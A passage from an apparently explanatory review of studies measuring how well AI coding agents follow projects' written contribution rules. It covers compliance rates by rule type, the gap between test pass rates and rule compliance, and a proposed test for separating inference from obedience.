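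The effect also depends on the kind of rule. These are average compliance rates for the same scaffold, in percent.

| Kind of rule | Address only | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Specialised changes | 70.9 | 74.2 |
| Tests | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Documentation | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Commits | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| Code quality | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| Pull requests and releases | 36.4 | 51.6 |
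| AI-assisted contributions | 15.3 | 26.6 |

Agents already follow most style rules, which agree with common practice and with the code around them. Commit rules are more arbitrary. Django's rules call for commit summaries in the past tense with a full stop at the end. Most projects follow the opposite convention, and here the rules file adds 27 points.

The low score for AI-assisted contributions is partly unfair. Some of these rules require a person to certify that they have read the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do. Dang and colleagues also took the rules from current documentation, while the tasks use versions of the code from 2023 or earlier, so an agent that copied an old practice could break a rule the project adopted later.

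Dang and colleagues label 529 of the 823 checks as approximate, because the documentation leaves room for interpretation, and estimate from a human review that about 87% of all the checks are correct. When they used only the exact checks, every model still complied more often with the local file, by a larger margin.

Pass rates barely reflect whether a model follows a project's written rules. With the local file, average compliance rose by 8.7 points in mini-SWE-agent, while the average pass rate fell by 0.3. In He and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek with RepoNorm's rules passed the functional tests on 83 of 121 tasks but met every applicable rule on only 10 of those. An ordinary benchmark would give all 83 solutions the same credit. It would also give a model no credit for learning to keep a changelog, unless a test depended on it.

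### Separating inference from obedience

An agent's behavior without a written rule is the best starting point for measuring what it infers from code, but that behavior may not come from inference alone. Jinja is a popular public project, so a model may remember its conventions, and He and colleagues left the contribution guide in place. To isolate inference, researchers would have to remove the guide and then change the practice in the code, as Zhu and colleagues did with their endpoints.

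The gains from RepoNorm's rules and from the local file in SWE-CC estimate how much instructions add to what the agents would have done anyway. Where compliance is already high, these gains can't show how closely the agents follow instructions. For example, the 1-point gain on style rules could occur whether the agents follow the file closely or ignore it.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* measures only compliance with the rule present, which is at best a test of obedience and can be inflated by default habits. Gloaguen and colleagues compared runs with and without the file, but they counted resolved issues, so their success rates show whether the guidance was useful but don't identify where a practice came from.

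SWE-CC already contains the material for a stricter test. Django requires an issue number in its commit messages, while Flask forbids one. Researchers could swap these two written rules without changing the code or its history. In Django, an agent that relied on precedent or memory would then still include the number, while an agent that followed the written rule would omit it.
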